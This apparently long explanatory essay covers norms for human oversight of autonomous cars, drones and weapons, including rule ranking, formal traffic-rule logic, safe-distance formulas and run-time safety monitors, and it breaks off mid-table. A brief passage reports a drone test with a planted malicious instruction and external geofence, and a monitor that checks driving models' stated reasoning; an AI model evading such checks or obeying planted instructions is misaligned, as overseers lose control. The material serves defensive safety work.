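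### The parts of a complete norm

A clear rule on whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller would probably have prevented the collision, but a complete norm would also have to address several other things that went wrong that night.

A norm has to assign each decision to somebody. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight doesn't arise by itself, and that organisations must give each person involved a task with clear goals. A rule such as "The safety driver is responsible for safety" is too broad. In Tempe, the safety driver was not alerted when Uber's software was leaving the braking to her. A useful rule would have specified who brakes for an object in the car's path, and when.

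Instructions can conflict even when everyone has a clear task, so the norm must specify which one prevails. For a car, an instruction to stop could usually outrank an instruction to go, whoever gives it, because a needless stop tends to do less harm than a wrong start. That ranking fails on a railway crossing, where stopping is dangerous, and for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in mid-air.

Any division of decisions between human and machine applies only under certain conditions, and its start and end must be clear to both sides. The TCAS rule starts with the instruction to the crew and ends when they report that the conflict is over. For a robotaxi, the conditions would include its operational design domain (ODD), and probably also a working connection and enough staff on duty. The limits on time and area in the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons have the same purpose.

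The norm must also state when the machine has to request a human decision and what it does if no one responds. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo cars waited at junctions for a response, which is a tolerable default for one car but a bad one when hundreds do it. A better rule might have made the cars pull over before sending the request. For a drone, the default is the lost-link procedure.

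A person who has to decide needs information and time. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging and tried to warn Zurich, but the phone lines weren't working. The norm should state what the person must be able to see and the minimum time they must have. If there is less time than that, the norm must specify a safe action for the machine to take without requesting a decision.

The norm should cover workload as well as qualifications, because a qualified person can still have too much to do. The Zurich controller was working at two screens, one of them for a late arrival at another airport, while his colleague rested. His employer, Skyguide, had for years tolerated having one controller work alone at night while the other rested. The norm should also require a response when staff are short, such as accepting fewer aircraft or calling cars back to their depot.

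Someone must have the power to stop the machine, and the norm should also say who may restart it. Changing the machine is a separate power, and a norm that covers only decisions on the road leaves managers free to remove the safeguards it depends on. On the night of the Überlingen collision, technicians in Zurich had taken part of the controllers' collision warning system out of service for maintenance, and the controller apparently did not know which functions were unavailable. Uber could likewise reduce the protections in its test cars without anyone else's consent.

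Finally, the norm must specify what the company records and who answers for a failure. Recordings allowed investigators to reconstruct the Überlingen collision to the second. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide, holding the people who had arranged the night shift responsible. In 2004, before those convictions, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller.

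Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants crash reports for driverless cars to state whether the car was outside its ODD, whether it had asked a person to intervene and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants companies to report the miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates.

### The school-bus question in numbers

In Austin, a Waymo car drove past a school bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. A calculation with invented values shows how much weight the car should give such an answer.

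Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure the signals are active when it asks. Agents wrongly say "No" 2 per cent of the time when the signals are active, and rightly say "No" 95 per cent of the time when they are not. In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are active in 900, and agents say "No" in 18 of those. They also say "No" in 95 of the other 100.

chance that the signals are active after a "No" = 18 / (18 + 95) = 0.16

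Agents recognise active signals 98 per cent of the time, but when an agent answers "No", there is still about a one-in-six chance that the signals are active. The chance is this high because the car already had good evidence that they were active, so agents give few "No" answers and a large share of those are wrong.

Now suppose that passing a bus with active signals does, on average, 1,000 times as much harm as a delay. That average covers many harmless passes and a few terrible ones. The expected harm of driving on equals about 160 delays, and the harm of waiting equals one, so the car should wait. The exact figure of 1,000 hardly matters, because waiting would be better even if passing were only seven times as harmful as a delay.

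If the agent says "Yes", the chance that the signals are active rises to 99 per cent, and the car should wait then too. At 90 per cent confidence, neither answer should change what the car does. Asking therefore brings no benefit and could lead to a mistake.

The answer becomes useful when the car's estimate is less certain. The table gives the expected harm from driving on, measured in delays, so the car should drive on only where the value is below 1.

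| Car's estimate that signals are active | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 159 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 21 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| 4% | 0.9 | 0.02 |

The last column is optimistic, because two agents watching the same dim video may well make the same mistake. The 2 per cent error rate would also have to be measured in hard cases like this one. If agents missed active signals in 10 per cent of such cases, one "No" would leave a 49 per cent chance that the signals were active in the original example. The car's estimates also have to be accurate, so that when it reports 90 per cent, the signals are active nine times in ten. A company could check both the agents' error rate and the car's estimates from its logs.

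A car that always waited could block a street behind a broken-down bus with jammed stop arms, so the norm needs a way to end the wait that doesn't depend on repeating the same question. With the same invented values and some invented time limits, the norm could read as follows.

1. The automated driving system (ADS) decides whether to stop for a school bus. If it puts the chance of active signals above 4 per cent, it stops until it detects that the lights are off and the arms folded, or the bus has left.
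2. If the chance is between 0.1 and 4 per cent, the car stops and asks a remote agent two separate questions: whether the vehicle is a school bus, and whether any lights are flashing or arms extended. It goes only if the answers rule out active signals.
3. An instruction to wait prevails over an instruction to go. A police officer at the scene may overrule both.
4. The agent sees live video and the preceding ten seconds, and has at least 15 seconds to answer. If no answer comes, the car keeps waiting.
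5. After three minutes, a supervisor contacts the bus operator or the police. The supervisor may release the car only when someone at the scene confirms that no child is crossing.
6. Agents must have passed a test on the state's school-bus laws, and they handle one request at a time.
7. If the car's cameras are obscured or its connection fails, it treats every stopped school bus as having active signals.
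8. The duty manager may withdraw cars from school routes at any time. Only the company's safety board may change these values or return the cars to service, and it must tell the regulator.
9. The company records the video, the car's estimate, the questions, the answers and who gave them. It answers for any harm that results when its staff have followed this procedure.

If the Austin car's estimate was above 4 per cent, as its decision to stop suggests, it would not have sent the agent a question under this norm. Real software may not be able to apply such a precise cut-off, so a company could use a cruder test, such as whether the software has detected a flashing light or an extended arm in the last few seconds.

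### Three real texts

The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, in two parallel versions. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where regulators approve a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law. Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. Governments have six months from 30 July to object, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). It should take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

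Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles creates the role of "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off a vehicle's automated driving and approve certain manoeuvres remotely. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), this law is separate from the German rules for Level 3 cars, whose drivers must be able to take back control at any time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the third text in the table, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table also includes neighbouring articles where they cover points that Article 14 does not.

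| Part of the norm | UN driving rules | German law | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what | ADS drives; some features need a person ready to take over | ADS drives; supervisor approves manoeuvres that would break traffic law | Depends on the system |
| Who prevails | Unsettled for remote advice | Car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people | Overseer can override the output |
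| Conditions | ODD | Approved operating area | Purpose stated by the provider |
| When the machine asks | When a person must take over; no clear rule for remote help | When going on would break traffic law | No rule |
| If no answer comes | Minimal risk condition if the person in the car doesn't respond; remote help unsettled | Car is already in a minimal risk condition | No rule |
| Information and time | Car checks that the person is ready | Data to judge the situation, with enough time | Enough to understand the system; no minimum time |
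| Qualifications and workload | No defined role for remote assistants | Technical qualification, driving licence and training; no fixed number of vehicles | Article 26 requires competence and training; no workload limit |
| Who may stop it | Authorised people can shut it down remotely | Supervisor, at any time | Overseer, with a stop button or similar |
| Who may change it | Manufacturer, through controlled updates; no learning while driving | Manufacturer, within its federal permit | Another article requires reassessment after major changes |
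| What the company records | Driving data and critical events | Approvals, outside commands, software version, connection quality | Article 12 requires automatic logs |
| Who answers | Manufacturer for safety; national law for liability | Vehicle's keeper, with insurance that also covers the supervisor | Duties for providers and users; no rule on liability |

The German law comes closest to a complete norm. Suppose a lorry is blocking the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. The car must first enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor orders a different one, the car must check it and refuse if it would put people at risk. The car must also enter a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio connection.

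Under this arrangement the car needs the supervisor's approval to break a traffic rule, but the supervisor can't make it perform a manoeuvre that its software identifies as dangerous. The software may miss some dangers, such as a child hidden behind a bus. The law also sets no acceptable error rate for supervisors, so a German operator could comply fully without knowing how often its supervisors approve the wrong manoeuvre.

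### What the UN rules leave open

The UN rules are much clearer about a person in the driver's seat than about one in an operations centre. They distinguish features that need a "fallback user", who must take over on request, from features that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", which is roughly the same as the minimal risk condition in other standards.

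Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, point out that even this part does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN vehicle documents. They propose that the ADS should give up control gradually as the user takes over, and be able to take it back if the vehicle becomes unsafe. They also want the car to confirm that the user can reach the controls, has looked at more than one relevant area and has responded properly. These checks would make it harder for a driver to pass by glancing up and touching the wheel. The group working on such amendments has until January 2029 to deliver them.

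The drafters postponed most of the work on remote staff. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* notes that the text mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which disables the ADS until somebody with authority lifts the order. The text also uses both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" for support given to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. The drafters could not agree on definitions, and according to a proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they never intended a difference between the two terms.

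Britain has suggested that the next version should cover what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive. That would fill an important gap, since the largest commercial services have remote agents but no fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an expert group on human factors had warned the UN's working party that nobody should assume remote handling is a viable backup. The group wanted a separate safety case for each use of remote support.

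An earlier EU regulation from 2022, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, does settle one of these points. The French transport ministry's DGITM (2024) quotes the regulation's definition of a remote operator, who "shall not drive" the vehicle while the ADS continues to perform the driving task. This wording would rule out Tesla's practice of letting staff steer a stuck car, but it wouldn't prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer that sends the car past a school bus.

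The drafters have also disagreed about police officers and others who direct traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British proposal in April would have required the ADS to have ways to detect and respond to their instructions, but would have let manufacturers rely on remote staff, or on the officer driving the car, for the response. A competing proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would make the ADS itself responsible for both detection and response. Manufacturers would find the British version easier to meet, but it depends on an agent being available when the officer gives an instruction.

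Where the car should wait is also unsettled. SAE International maintains in its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that a vehicle leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user. In July the drafters postponed deciding what follows if the stopping place contributes to a collision.

### The short reach of Article 14

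Article 14 of the EU AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI, but it barely applies to cars, drones or weapons. Motor vehicles and uncrewed aircraft are covered by other EU product laws, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them. Instead, the European Commission must take requirements such as Article 14 into account when it writes future rules for those products. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

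It covers some related software, such as AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. If police used AI to identify people from a drone's video, two people would normally have to confirm each match separately before anyone acted on it.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and a year later for AI in regulated products. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

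Even where Article 14 applies, it describes what an overseer must be able to do and leaves others to set most of the norm. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not achieve much, since Skitka's students showed automation bias even though the experimenters had warned them that their computer aid was imperfect.

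### Are detailed norms too rigid?

Critics of detailed norms can point out that nobody can list every situation in advance. If the school bus caught fire with its stop arms out, a car following the norm above would still wait behind it for the arms to fold. Detailed norms can also tie regulators to one kind of technology. The 4 per cent cut-off works only if the software produces a probability for each object, which a single neural network that turns camera images into steering may not do. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether such systems need different provisions.

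The UN drafters tried to avoid this rigidity. Their rules rely more on audited safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). When the forum adopted the rules, associations of carmakers and parts suppliers praised them for leaving room for innovation, according to the same source.

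That flexibility could lead two companies to different safety standards. An ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and draft guidance would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that concept. Consumer Reports objects that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. It also fears that, without independent checks, safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. China has based its national regulation on the UN draft but added more detailed provisions.

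The critics are right about the burning bus, but the remedy is to add an exception and give someone the authority to use it. The TCAS rule, which settles who prevails but leaves the flying to the pilots, has an exception for manoeuvres that would endanger the aircraft. The school-bus norm could similarly let a car back away from immediate danger at walking pace, without passing the bus. The German supervisor can already approve exceptions to ordinary traffic rules. But each exception weakens the norm a little. A crew that distrusted TCAS could persuade itself that climbing was dangerous, so exceptions should be narrow, and people who use them should have to explain why afterwards.

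How detailed a norm should be depends on how often a decision comes up and how quickly someone has to make it. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write than general standards but less to apply, which makes them better for situations that recur often. Cars meet school buses every weekday, and two crews on a collision course have well under a minute, so both cases justify precise rules. The decision to take Waymo's cars off the freeways was rarer and less urgent. For a decision like that, the norm probably only needs to specify who makes it and what data the company must hand over.

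## How can a machine be made to follow such norms?

Before a car can follow a rule such as "an instruction to wait prevails over an instruction to go", engineers must translate it from words into a form that software can compute. The software needs a way to tell whether a planned movement would break a rule, and a way to choose a movement when every available one breaks a rule.

### Ranking the rules

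A "rulebook" lets a machine choose between bad options. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method's use at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule gives a possible outcome a score for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to exceed it does so as briefly as possible. The rulebook ranks the rules by priority.

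Suppose a cyclist is in a car's lane, too close for the car to stop in time. A solid line separates the lane from the oncoming lane, which is empty. The scores below are invented, but Censi and colleagues give a similar example with an unspecified obstacle.

| Rule, highest priority first | Brake in lane | Brake and cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Don't hit people (impact speed, m/s) | 4 | 0 |
| Don't cross a solid line (seconds across it) | 0 | 3 |
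| Keep the ride comfortable (sideways acceleration, m/s²) | 0 | 4 |

The planner compares the two options on the highest rule where they differ. Crossing the line scores better on that rule, so the car crosses, and the planner ignores the lower rows. If the planner added up weighted scores instead, enough seconds across the line could outweigh hitting the cyclist.

Under a strict ranking, any improvement on the top rule, however small, outweighs any loss on the rules below it, so a top rule that counted every remote risk of injury could prevent the car from ever driving. Designers therefore have to decide which risks are small enough to score zero. The original rulebook method also assumes that the planner knows the outcome of each movement, but a car facing a school bus may have only a probability that the bus's signals are active. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation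 under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes.

A rulebook guarantees only that the planner picks whichever of the movements it considers best satisfies the ranked rules. In a test of the planner for nuTonomy's Renault Zoe research car, researchers simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it would have more distance to slow down. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the planner kept the car in its lane, even though the impact would be faster.

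Both plans followed their rulebooks, so the method can't settle which was right. If a pedestrian had stepped illegally into the car's lane, a ranking by fault alone might favour hitting the pedestrian over hitting an oncoming car. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and consider the order of everything below it open to discussion. They want regulators, not engineers, to set the safety and liability priorities after a public debate.

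Their production software had about 15 rules, for a limited area of operation. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. The ranking may also have to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may rank above staying on its own side of the road.

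### Translating traffic law into logic

Somebody has to define each rule precisely enough for software to check it. Many researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "always" or "at some point in the last three seconds". In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules into this language, drawing on legislation, court decisions and lawyers' advice.

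German law requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The researchers first restated this in more exact language that lawyers could check. They added that if another car cuts in, the driver has a fixed time to restore the gap. Next, they defined terms such as "in the same lane" and "in front of" by the positions of the cars. Finally, they combined the terms into a formula, which in slightly simplified form is:

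G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O₃(cut-in begins) ⇒ safe distance )

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", O₃ means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and ⇒ means "implies". So, at every moment, if another car is ahead in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds, the car behind must be at a safe distance.

Some legal terms have no obvious numerical meaning. The researchers had to choose values for them.

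| Vague term | Chosen meaning |
|---|---|
| Only slightly faster than the traffic on the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Braking abruptly on an empty road | Slowing by more than 2 m/s² |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same, but at 30 km/h or less |

Another team could defend different values, and a court might reject any of them in a particular case. Even "safe distance" is open to interpretation. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, points out that the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind many national traffic laws, doesn't clearly define how large a safe distance is. With a formula for safe distance, software can determine without ambiguity whether a car obeyed the formula, provided the data are right, but lawyers still have to judge whether the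 formula matches the law.

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each lasting several seconds. About 63 per cent of the vehicles kept a safe distance throughout, even though the distance rule was lenient. With the values they chose, when two cars are both travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the one behind needs a gap of only 11 metres. About 78 per cent of the vehicles kept to the speed limit, and only 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. A car that obeyed every rule would therefore drive differently from most of the traffic around it.

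Knowing only whether a movement breaks a rule is of little use to a planner that has to break one rule or another. Software can also calculate how close the movement comes to breaking the rule, or by how much it breaks it. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses this margin to turn rules in temporal logic into the violation scores that a rulebook requires.

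A car can also obey every rule now but make a later violation unavoidable. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long lorry as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner that predicts only a few seconds ahead doesn't detect the problem until the car no longer has time to move back into its lane. The paper's planner, trained by trial and error, responds as soon as the sign is within sensor range.

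### Calculating a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids this problem for one common danger, running into the car ahead. Three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They doubted that test driving alone could prove a car safe enough. They wanted self-driving cars to cause no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours of driving. Showing this through test driving would take about 30 billion miles, over 100 times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026, and developers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

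RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. They include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is limited. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

safe distance = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × B)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
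| u | Speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
| t | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Most the rear car might accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least the rear car will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | Most the car ahead might brake | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. During its response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead travels 25 metres before it stops, so the gap has to be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

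If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within half a second, at 4 m/s² or more, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead from behind. The proof assumes that the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of about 45 metres, and a car that crashes into a stationary lorry stops even more abruptly. The rear car must also be able to brake as hard as the formula assumes. If a wet road reduces its braking to 3 m/s² while the car ahead can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap grows to about 59 metres.

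Engineers could assume that the car ahead might stop instantly, but the gap would then be 65 metres and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values for such assumptions. They show that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held. A car following RSS could still be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't prevent its neighbours from hitting it.

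*ScenePilot* (2026) calls RSS widely adopted but notes that its distances are intentionally conservative. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that its rules have no legal basis, so a car could follow RSS and still break traffic law.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof, to confirm that the rule for following another car prevents collisions. The proof also covers code derived from the mathematical model, and the researchers tested this code in simulation. For existing driving software, engineers can instead compare its behaviour with a model while it runs. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) does this in simulators for the part of the open-source driving system Autoware that keeps a car on its planned path.

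### A simple controller as backup

Engineers often can't prove that a complex controller will always act safely, particularly if it is a neural network or a human. Run-time assurance lets them use such a controller without that proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an arrangement in which a primary controller normally operates the machine, a monitor checks what the controller is about to do, and a simpler backup controller takes over or corrects the command if necessary. Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, works this way, with the pilot as the primary controller.

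The monitor has to act before the machine breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet (0.6 metres) from a wall and moving towards it at 100 mph (161 km/h). The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it. The monitor must therefore keep the machine in states from which the backup can still keep it within its limits.

Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, used this method to keep a fast drone inside a geofence. A human pilot flew the drone, and the backup controller could bring it to a hover and move it away from the fence. A small onboard computer calculated 400 times a second where the drone would go if the backup took over at that moment. It then mixed the two sets of commands:

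command = s × pilot's command + (1 − s) × backup's command

Far from the fence, s is almost 1 and the pilot has full control. As the drone's margin for stopping inside the fence shrinks, s falls towards zero and the backup gradually takes over.

In one outdoor test, the pilot flew the drone at the fence at up to 104 km/h and tried to push through it. The drone began to brake 15 metres away and came no closer than 1.7 metres. In another, the pilot stopped sending commands when the drone was 70 metres up, to imitate a lost link. The drone fell until it reached 60 km/h, and the backup then stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground. The drone also stayed within its limits in all four other flights that the researchers plotted.

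The mathematical guarantee that the drone never crosses the fence, whatever the pilot does, depends on an accurate model of how the drone responds to commands. To stop as it did in the first test, the drone had to slow at about three times the acceleration of gravity. A heavier drone that could slow at only 5 m/s² would need more than 80 metres to stop from the same speed, so with the same settings it would cross the fence. The guarantee also depends on satellite positioning and motion sensors. If jamming shifted the measured position by 10 metres, the drone could hover 8 metres outside the fence while its software calculated that it was inside.

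Developers can replace the primary controller without repeating the proof, because the proof covers only the monitor and the backup. But they need a backup action that is safe for long enough. A small drone can hover until its battery runs low, and an aeroplane can circle. A car can stop, though it may then block an ambulance.

### When the machine misperceives the scene

A correct rule can still fail if the machine misperceives its surroundings. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that if a car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead, RSS cannot guarantee that it won't hit that vehicle. The software would treat the lane as empty and calculate no gap. If the cameras miss a school bus's stop arms, the car can drive past without violating its own formula. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a stationary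 object, so even a perfect rule about moving pedestrians would not have applied to her.

Perception can fail even in simple scenes. For *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), researchers drove towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person, at 10 and 25 mph (16 and 40 km/h). In the slower test, the software at first detected the sign with high confidence, then lost that confidence. Both tests led to unsafe conditions. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a case in recorded traffic where software missed a car in its own lane for 38 frames. These examples don't show how often perception fails in commercial robotaxis.

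Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems, each able to detect any given object. If each missed a dangerous object in one hour out of 32,000, both would miss one at the same time in about one hour in a billion. That would reduce the testing needed from billions of hours to a feasible number, unless low sun or a mistake in shared training data caused both systems to fail at once.

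### Learned planners and language models

An end-to-end driving system uses a single neural network to turn sensor data into a planned path or steering. Engineers can't simply write a rule into that network, because it learns its behaviour from examples. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most public research reports better test scores and offers no formal guarantee. It predicts that practical systems will need something to monitor or constrain the network while the car is driving. Run-time assurance suits this purpose because the monitor checks the proposed path regardless of how the network produced it.

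*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) tested such a check on a large language model. The software describes the traffic in words, and the model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in the main tests) ranks three actions, such as "slow down and stay in lane". The software translates each action into temporal logic. It then calculates every position the car could reach while carrying out the action and avoiding the places other vehicles might occupy. If no such position remains at some point in the next few seconds, the software rejects the action and checks the next one. If all three fail, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre, usually braking.

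In one scenario, the researchers told the model to drive faster as the car approached a junction. Its first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, and its second was to enter that lane at a steady speed. The collision check rejected both because the car would have hit the vehicle ahead. Slowing down in the current lane passed that check but broke the traffic rules. The car was already too close to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbade, so it braked to a stop as a fail-safe. A rulebook could have settled the conflict by ranking the two rules.

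The researchers also compared their system with DiLu, an earlier language-model planner without this check, in simulated motorway traffic. They ran each version 30 times in each of three settings.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Time steps spent in fail-safe | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | Not applicable | 95–117 m |
| Checked against other cars' likeliest movements | 73–83% | 7% | 94–114 m |
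| Checked against all movements the model allows | 100% | 4–8% | 86–114 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% | 70–86 m |

Checking only the most likely movements wasn't enough, because other drivers sometimes do something unlikely. Adding the traffic rules made the car brake much more and travel less far, partly because most runs began with the cars too close together. Even then, the car obeyed all three rules without a collision in only about 20 of 30 time steps, compared with 8 to 12 for DiLu. The simulator supplied the positions of the other cars, so the results don't account for perception errors.

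Stating the traffic rules in the model's instructions made its first choice only slightly more likely to be safe, so an instruction is a poor substitute for a check. The check took about 0.03 seconds, while GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer, long enough for a car travelling at 20 metres per second to cover 111 metres. A much smaller model running on a local computer answered in 0.7 seconds, still longer than the half-second response time in the RSS example.

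Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they propose a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre described in that reasoning. The monitor could catch a swerve when the reasoning described a stop, but the car would still need a separate safety check, because the monitor would miss a dangerous manoeuvre that matched its description.

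Researchers have also put language models in charge of real drones, with a geofence enforced outside the model. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports a flight test in which a script ordered a drone to fly to a point 30 metres beyond the fence. The server that passes commands to the aircraft rejected the order, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. The researchers also tested a radio switch that lets a person cut the motors. In a separate trial on a real aircraft, the language model refused to follow a malicious instruction they had planted. One refusal is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a differently worded attack. The fence protects better against flying out of bounds because it doesn't depend on the model's answer, but it can't prevent a harmful action inside the permitted area.

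## How could norms prevent effects that nobody foresaw?

A geofence keeps a drone inside its boundary whether the trouble comes from a gust of wind, a software error or a malicious instruction, so the people who set the boundary don't have to predict the cause. Most rules are less general. A rule about school buses, for example, only addresses a hazard that somebody had already thought of.

Norms can still reduce the harm from effects that nobody foresaw. They can limit how much a machine does before people have seen how it behaves, make it act cautiously under uncertainty, and require companies to report what happens. They can also give someone the power to withdraw the machine quickly.

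### Limiting the damage in advance

The harm a hidden fault does depends on how far the machines travel before someone stops them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software update makes a car do something dangerous once every 100,000 miles, and that each car drives 100 miles a day. The company recognises the pattern after three incidents and needs another 14 days to correct it. On average, the results for two fleets would be:

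| | 100 cars | 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per day | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| Time until the third incident | 30 days | Less than a day |
| Further incidents before the correction | 1.4 | 56 |
| Total incidents | 4.4 | 59 |

The larger fleet reveals the fault sooner but does far more harm while the company works on it. Giving the update to 100 cars first would prevent most of that harm. Taking all 4,000 cars off the road within a day of the third incident would also prevent most of it, cutting the further incidents from 56 to 4. Both measures work even if nobody knows what the fault is. The same reasoning supports the limits on area, duration and number of attacks in the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons.

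Releasing software in stages also delays repairs. When Waymo corrected a fault in its cars' behaviour near school buses in November 2025, it took 12 days to update the whole fleet, and police cited a car for the old behaviour on the ninth day after the rollout began. A company can reasonably release a repair faster than a new feature, though a hurried repair may introduce new faults.

Tighter limits also help after someone has found a problem but before anyone can fix it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. The permanent repair was not ready, but by 20 April, according to NHTSA, Waymo had restricted the weather in which its cars could operate and updated their maps. A car parked during a storm won't drive into floodwater, even if its software would still make the wrong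 decision there.

### Searching for hazards on paper

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Pulling over is usually a sensible default after a crash, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but in this case it made the pedestrian's injuries worse.

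Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of looking for such cases before they happen. Traditional methods mostly examine what happens when a part breaks, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as intended.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For a robotaxi, this includes remote agents, managers and regulators as well as the software and brakes. Next, they consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The results for the command to pull over after a collision might look like this.

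| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
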